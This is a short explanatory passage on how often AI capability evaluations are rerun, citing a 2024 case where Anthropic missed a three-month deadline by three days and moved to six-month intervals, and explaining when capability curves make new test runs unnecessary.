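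Testing more often isn't always better. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were refining their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Falling prices don't always require new runs either, because a developer with a capability curve can look up the score at the budget an attacker can now afford. It needs new runs if that budget exceeds the largest one it tested, or if better scaffolds would now produce higher scores than the curve shows.
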